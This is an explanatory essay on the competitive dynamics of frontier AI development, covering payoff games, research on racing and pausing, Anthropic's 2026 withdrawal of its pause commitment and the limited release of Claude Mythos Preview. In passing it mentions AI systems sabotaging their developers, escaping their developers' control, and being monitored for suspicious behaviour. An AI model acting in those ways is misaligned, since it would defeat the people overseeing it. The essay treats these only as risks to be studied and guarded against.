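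The prize is worth 10. If only one developer goes, it takes the whole prize. If both go or both hold, they split it. If either or both go, there is a probability d of a disaster in which each developer loses 100, even if one of them held. They choose at the same time, and each wants the best result on average. If d is 3 per cent, for example, going alone is worth 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 7 on average.

| What they do | Risk of 3 per cent | Risk of 6 per cent |
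|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 5 each | 5 each |
| One goes, one holds | 7 for the one that goes, −3 for the other | 4 for the one that goes, −6 for the other |
| Both go | 2 each | −1 each |

At 3 per cent, a developer whose rival holds gets 7 by going and 5 by holding. If the rival goes, the developer gets 2 by going and loses 3 by holding. Going is better either way, so both go and get 2 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

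At 6 per cent, each developer does best by copying the other. If the rival holds, holding gains 5 and going gains 4, but if the rival goes, holding loses 6 and going loses 1. The situation is therefore stable when both hold and when both go. Game theorists call this kind of trust problem a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

The threshold is a 5 per cent risk, at which releasing alone is worth exactly as much to a developer as both waiting. If developers believe the risk is lower, each has reason to abandon the gate even if it trusts the other to wait. If they believe it is higher, each has reason to release only if it doubts that the other will wait.

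### How much trust it takes

If the risk is 6 per cent, a developer should hold only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold too. The confidence it needs is 5 per cent divided by the risk, so a risk of 10 per cent requires 50 per cent confidence and a risk of 20 per cent requires 25 per cent.

Each developer must also guess what the other believes. Suppose both put the risk at 10 per cent, but A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B puts it at 3 per cent. A developer that believes the risk is 3 per cent will go whatever the other does, so A can be at most 40 per cent sure that B will hold. That is too low for A to hold, so A goes. If B guesses A's reasoning, B goes too, and the gate fails even though both developers feared the disaster enough to hold.

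*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a more general rule for two countries. Let A be the value of coming first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, and c the expected loss from a disaster. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust problem if it is smaller. With A at 10 and both B and x at zero, the rule gives the same switch at 5 per cent. If a careful developer still had a 30 per cent chance of winning, the switch would fall to 2 per cent.

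Several other writers think a large enough shared danger makes cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, assuming that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that accumulating risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

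*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to the heads of AI companies, noting that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. In the post's version of the game, a risk of 10 per cent makes an agreement feasible if disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But those estimates cover AI development as a whole, and the risk from releasing one model is presumably much smaller. Executives could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma at each release even if they fear the combined effect of all the releases.

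*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, identifies five conditions that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs. The game at 6 per cent gives a sense of how much each of those four could matter.

| Condition | A change of one point | Confidence needed, down from 83 per cent |
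|---|---|---|
| More to gain from cooperating | Both holding is worth 6 each, not 5 | 71 per cent |
| Less to gain from defecting alone | Going alone is worth 3, not 4 | 71 per cent |
| Less to lose from being let down | Holding alone costs 5, not 6 | 80 per cent |
| More to lose if everyone defects | Both going costs 2 each, not 1 | 80 per cent |

In this game, rewarding joint restraint or penalising a lone defector helps more than reducing the losses of the developer left behind. Askell and colleagues also warn that when one company visibly loses trust in another, the second has a reason to lose trust in the first.

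### Why knowing your rivals can be dangerous

Real developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of care. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

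A team's own safe win is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the team's hostility, so a team with a hostility of 1 values it no more than a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which capability ranges from 0 to 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Hostility | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
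|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more hostility raise the risk of disaster, and so, more surprisingly, does knowing each other's capability. When every team has this knowledge, the strongest always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the second team no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. At a hostility of 1, the winner's safety level equals its lead, so a team that is 0.8 ahead causes a disaster 20 per cent of the time, and a team that is 0.1 ahead does so 90 per cent of the time. Teams that don't know how close the race is lack this reason to cut safety so far.

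The result has exceptions. Armstrong and colleagues find that if skill matters little and hostility is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that public knowledge is usually safer, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. States that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, which can outweigh the extra recklessness of states that discover they are close.

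### Safety research that backfires

In the two-developer game, better safety techniques can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose going carries a 6 per cent risk and the developers trust each other enough to hold, so no disaster happens. Researchers then find a technique that cuts the risk of going to 4 per cent. Going is now the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, so both go. The actual risk rises from zero to 4 per cent, and each developer's expected payoff falls from 5 to 1.

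Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied this effect, called risk compensation, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of two states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the states are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than expected, or even does harm, because the states become more willing to use them. Once both developers would deploy anyway, further safety improvements lower the risk. In the example, a technique that cut the risk from 4 per cent to 1 per cent would help everyone.

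In the same model, narrowing the gap between rivals can raise or lower the danger. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is only slightly behind cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A leader deciding whether it can safely wait therefore faces more danger from a very hostile rival just behind it than from a weak one.

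### When developers can respond to each other

Developers make many decisions over several years, and they can change course when a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each pause, race at full speed or choose any pace in between. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of that research.

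If the danger is low, firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing. If the danger is in a middle range, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the trust problem. If the danger is high, pacing remains stable but constant racing does not, because a leader gains by slowing down even against a rival that never slows.

This last case has no equivalent in the simple game, where one developer cannot reduce the risk by waiting once the other has gone ahead. In the newer model, the danger depends on the most capable firm, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer until its rival catches up.

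Faster safety research also makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If the risk is constant once a firm is ahead of safety research, the level of danger needed to sustain pacing depends on how much faster than that research a firm can go. Speeding up the research from half of a firm's top speed to nine-tenths cuts that level by four-fifths. But safety research can also weaken restraint by making it less dangerous to go ahead without waiting.

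Fudenberg and Koh also examine models that companies use internally before outsiders can see them. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay before a model becomes public is short enough, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. This differs from the earlier finding that ignorance is safer because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once and cannot retaliate. When firms can retaliate, being able to see that a rival has kept its word matters a lot.

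Retaliation has limits if the race has a finish. Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose again in every round until one of them builds artificial general intelligence. At the 3 per cent risk in the first table, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone if the prize arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one speed and the prize has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Cooperation is then stable only if a country earns about 0.2 more from caution than from haste in each round without the prize. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 2 more. Developers are therefore likely to find restraint harder to sustain as they come to think the finish is close.

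### What a lead buys

A developer that is well ahead might use some of its lead to be more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make superintelligence safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to.

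Suppose first that the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and a small advantage matters a lot. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. Under the model's formulas, both states race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust problem, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

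A large lead may make only the leading state cautious. If one state would win 95 per cent of the time at equal speed, it pauses regardless of how bad a disaster would be, because it will probably win anyway. The other state keeps racing unless a disaster would be about four times as bad as a win is good, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent.

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as one actor that makes a single choice. A leading company might be less patient than the leading state in their model, since its lead may last only months and its investors may want to take advantage of it.

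### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

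The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move, with the odds of an unsafe choice almost twice as high after the rival had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less consistent.

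The researchers had not planned the analysis that found these patterns, and a game with small stakes is a weak guide to how company leaders decide. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without a rival. The results do fit the idea that players copy what they see, as they would in a trust problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same race and found that they played more extreme strategies than people, so they would be poor substitutes for human players in such research.

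### What the models may get wrong

Developers can also profit from a reputation for safety. If customers would pay a developer 3 extra for holding, the prisoner's dilemma at 3 per cent would become a trust problem. If they would pay more than 5 extra, the developer would hold whatever its rival did. Askell and colleagues expect this incentive to be weaker in AI than in most industries, because customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex system is. They are also unsure that coming first is worth so much, since companies that enter later can learn from the leader's mistakes. If coming second is nearly as good, the dilemma largely disappears.

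The race may also be partly rhetoric, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025. Exaggerated talk of a race matters a great deal in a trust problem, though not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer would go anyway. In a trust problem, a developer that wrongly believes its rival will go has a good reason to go first. The rival sees this and does the same, so the false belief comes true. Askell and colleagues similarly think that treating companies as though they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

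The two-developer game also assumes that a disaster hurts both developers equally. Suppose instead that only a developer that went loses 100. At a risk below 5 per cent, each would still go, but above that each would hold whatever the other did, so neither would need to trust the other. Liability law could shift losses onto the developer that went, although a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would make developers hold, since each person's risks fell only on themselves and people often took them even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

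Perhaps the most important assumption is that the second developer to release adds no risk. The same reasoning about marginal risk lets developers weaken safeguards step by step. If each release instead carried an independent 6 per cent risk, the combined risk of two releases would be 11.6 per cent. Each developer would then lose 6.6 if both released, but only 6 if it held while its rival released, so it should hold even if it was sure that its rival would not. The assumption is reasonable for misuse if attackers can get the same help from either model, but less reasonable if each system might escape its developer's control in its own way.

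### Four remedies

If the risk were 6 per cent, inspections that made each developer 90 per cent sure the other was holding would be enough for both to hold. At 3 per cent, even certainty would not be enough, and any developer that went would have to face a penalty. A penalty of more than 2 would turn the dilemma into a trust problem, and one of more than 5 would make holding the better choice whatever the other developer did. This assumes that inspectors can see internal models as well as public ones, and that somebody has the power to punish. Askell and colleagues note that the American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better record than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a government regulator backs it.

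Sharing the gains makes winning less important. If a developer that held received 3 of the 10 when its rival went, the switch to a trust problem would come at a risk of 2 per cent instead of 5. At a risk of 6 per cent, the confidence a developer needs that its rival will hold would fall from 83 to 33 per cent. But a winner may not share once it no longer needs the loser's cooperation. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a bargain that rivals have a continuing interest in keeping. The one behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of leading are high, this works only for rivals that are neither too close together nor too far apart.

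Under coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses and tells other developers, who pause similar work until they have suitable safeguards. This would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to wait. The scheme depends on developers running comparable tests and reporting bad results honestly, even though a report stops their own work first. A developer that puts the risk at 3 per cent would still want to leave the scheme, and antitrust law may limit what companies can agree to.

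The most drastic remedy is to have a single project. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In the game, a single owner would get the whole 10 by holding and 10 minus the expected loss by going, so even a tiny risk would make it wait.

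That result assumes that the prize does not shrink during the wait and that nobody outside the project can take it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a US government project would need, without arguing for or against one. The list includes risk levels at which work must stop, a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse the training of a new model, and research into verifying international agreements. Hastings-Woodhouse expects such a project would probably aim to reach artificial general intelligence before America's adversaries. In that case the two players would be governments instead of companies, and the project would have the same reasons not to wait as any other developer with a rival.

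## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The previous version, from May 2025, had called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet, which means it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

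### What changed and what stayed

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to do either |
| Safeguards for future models | ASL-4, mostly undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, with no fixed list of measures |
| Protecting weights from states | Required at the higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
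| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for replacing a junior researcher | One threshold, for making two years' progress in one |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Cyberattacks | Under study, with no threshold | Not covered |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Covered under the AI research thresholds | A threshold of its own |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channels for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures.

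Replacing the lower AI research threshold had a more immediate effect. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. It had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report for each clearly more capable model, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 made these reports routine, but recommended rather than required that Anthropic show the risk was acceptable.

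### Anthropic's own plan and its advice to the industry

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
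| Helping expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
| AI systems with the access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on their abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that they will not do so |
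| Dramatically faster AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test its models' behaviour | Show that states, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

The two plans are similar for the first threshold, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ most for the last, where Anthropic expects the greatest danger but makes its weakest promises. The recommended controls for that threshold would restrict even the chief executive, but Anthropic writes that it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

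Asking developers for a strong argument instead of a fixed list of safeguards lets them adopt better methods as they find them. It also leaves more room for disagreement, since one developer may accept an argument that another would reject. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Reports and goals in place of a pause

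Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, including those Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

The reports must address total risk as well as marginal risk. Suppose all the leading companies' models together create a 2 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, and a new Anthropic model would raise it to 2.1 per cent. Anthropic could argue that its contribution was small, but it would have to acknowledge that the total was high. If it relied partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it would have to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe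 what it had done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, would have to approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide.

These rules would make it harder to hide the gradual increase in risk that can result when each company considers only its own contribution. They would not prevent the increase, since Anthropic could publish an alarming report and release the model anyway.

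The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to build a system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards and finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Another is to have AI search the company's development records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress openly. By 2 April it had met two of the goals by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching such projects is much easier than making them work, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

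### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic promises to respond to what its competitors do. "Highly capable" here means models that cross the threshold for dramatically faster AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
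| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promise to wait when it is ahead lasts only as long as its lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead and needed six months to finish its safeguards, it could proceed without finishing them once its rivals had caught up. The promise could still give Anthropic useful time to work on safeguards, and it applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by waiting.

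The promise to match careful competitors requires information about all of them. If Anthropic had four such rivals and were 90 per cent sure about each, it would be only 66 per cent sure about all four, assuming its errors were independent. If even one careless rival were close behind, neither promise to delay would apply. Neither promise covers a model that could help make biological weapons but has not crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

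### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for withdrawing the commitment: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models alone. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

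To illustrate the third reason, Anthropic cited the research institute RAND's view that its highest security standard, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. That level is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. The old policy required at least ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's Security Level 4. The example is relevant because Anthropic had expected that it might need more than ASL-4 at the highest AI research threshold, but it does not show that the old minimum was impossible to meet.

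Competition connects the three reasons. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This matches the two-developer game at a 6 per cent risk, where a developer that is certain its rival will release does better by releasing too, as long as the second release adds little risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a fuller case for it. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on if-then commitments. He argued that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In his view, the ASL-3 target had led many teams at Anthropic to work together on resisting jailbreaks, and they probably would not have done so well without it. But the ASL-4 targets were so distant that staff could only try long shots, or make small improvements and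 hope they would not need ASL-4 soon.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or imposing restrictions with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore do the company great harm, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. He expected staff to find it easier to report the risk honestly without an automatic pause, but an honest report then has less effect on what the company does.

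Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would work as a warning. He expected that, while the evidence remained ambiguous, people would dismiss Anthropic as alarmist and some rivals would welcome the chance to overtake it. He thought a call for a joint slowdown would carry more weight from a company that was winning. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but did not think anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

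### The escape clause

Anthropic had never promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund trace an exception that started as a narrow provision in the 2023 policy. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to prevent the catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, broadened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

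Version 3.0 therefore gave up less than it would have if the old promise had been unconditional. But it reversed the default. Under version 2, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker ones and promises to raise them only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two rules might often lead to the same decision. When it does not know, only the old rule would require strong safeguards.

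Williams and Freund argue that keeping the old policy and using the exception when needed would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the risk its own models added. Karnofsky also thought it would confuse staff to have one plan they were working towards and another, much more demanding one that nobody expected to meet.

### Readers who had taken it as binding

Many people had taken the pause as a firm promise, with good reason. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the relevant safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects statements by staff that reinforced this impression. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy.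 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy set clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Drake Thomas, an employee who supports the new version, conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were, and called this poor judgement. He also disclosed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic repeated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards in version 2.2. The board approved the change only shortly before Anthropic announced it, but outsiders who relied on the promise in 2025 did not know that people inside the company were reconsidering it.

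Some critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz took a similar view, giving Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced it to, but saying he would now treat its commitments as statements of intent. He expected other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse for almost any release. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

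Mowshowitz had more hope for stands a company takes when a problem arises than for promises about the future. Anthropic gave this view some support that April when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, even though the company's policy no longer covered cyberattacks. But outsiders cannot plan around a decision that depends entirely on a company's judgement at the time. Chris Painter of METR was also concerned that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

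### A more favourable view

Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, also reacted badly at first. They worried that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a prominent promise. Many companies had based their policies on Anthropic's, so others might use the change to justify weakening their own commitments without adding any new reporting. They also thought Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation if, as its argument implied, regulation was the only solution to the collective problem.

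They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve every release above a certain level of capability. They thought neither promise would have depended on its rivals or cost much.

On balance, Williams and Freund came to prefer the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that the company admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. No other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, especially for internal models. The Roadmap also gave outsiders specific goals to check, whereas Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4.

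This view may undervalue a promise that would probably fail in the end. The pressures Karnofsky describes show that staff took the possibility of a pause seriously, and some of that pressure produced better safeguards. Whether the Roadmap can replace that pressure depends on how embarrassed Anthropic would be to miss its own goals. Williams and Freund accept that the company will still mostly be assessing its own work.

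### Four revisions in five months

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and gives it approval over the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new weapons as replacing the rare experts a team would otherwise need |
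| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the AI research threshold again, and requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from public Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 also reduced staff access to the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now guarantees this for only 200 employees. Others with that clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

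The AI research threshold needed the most work. It is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

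Version 3.4 excludes cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because threefold annual growth takes two years to reach ninefold. But it is no faster than before, so the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

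The same threshold for highly capable models determines when both promises to delay can apply. Anthropic must also seek outside review of a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Reviewers see almost all of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. In February, Anthropic said that none of its current models required such reviews, but that it was already piloting them.

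Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold relies on METR's October assessment. At the low end of METR's range, progress was well short of doubling, so the new threshold is ambiguous, like the old ones. Anthropic removed evidence from the published assessment, which left the kind of gap that the rule on outside review is meant to address.

So far, OpenAI's conduct does not support the fear that rivals would quickly follow Anthropic in weakening their policies. OpenAI left its clause about competitors unchanged and tightened its safeguards for Astra, but the framework it is rewriting will be better evidence of its response.

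### How much was competition to blame?

Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because of competition. Without rivals, it could have paused while it worked on clearer tests and a definition of ASL-4. Even with perfect tests, it would still have faced the same rivals and a pause of perhaps years before it could protect its model weights from states. Clear test results might have persuaded governments to make everyone wait, as Anthropic had hoped, but they might also have led rivals to speed up.

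Anthropic was responding largely to competition it expected. No rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and keeping its position. It kept the safeguards it could maintain while competing and withdrew the requirements it feared would put it at a disadvantage. One would expect commercial pressure to work this way, even on people who sincerely believe that staying in the race is safer.

The gate was also badly specified, which made it easier to abandon. Anthropic had based its requirements on what would make the risk low, without knowing whether a company could meet them. A pause could therefore have lasted indefinitely, and the evidence that would trigger it was uncertain. A promise to delay each major release by a fixed number of weeks for testing would have offered less protection, but Anthropic would have known the length of the delay in advance and might have been more willing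 to accept it.

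## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not sell to the general public. It judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so it offered access only to organisations that could use it to make software safer. Nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Unlike OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, Anthropic had close commercial rivals, and government testers ran the same hacking tests on several companies' models, so we can estimate how long the head start lasted.

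### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which the company shared Mythos Preview. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source code. After using up Anthropic's free credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

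In the weeks before the launch, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

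Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself more widely. It hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try those safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model. It did not set a date for releasing the Mythos-class models or specify what test result the safeguards had to achieve.

### Finding flaws faster than people could fix them

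Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Companies with their own security staff could fix them quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of fixes into its latest release.

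Open-source software took much longer to repair because volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and paid outside security firms to check the results before reporting them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the number of reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count that includes flaws its other models found.

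| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers fixed about three a day. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since maintainers do not always announce them. Some reports also need no fix, because Anthropic sent more than half of them without an outside check. Even so, the number of reported flaws with no known fix roughly tripled, to almost 4,500.

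Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure is probably too low, because it can't include flaws that have not yet been fixed. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported.

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

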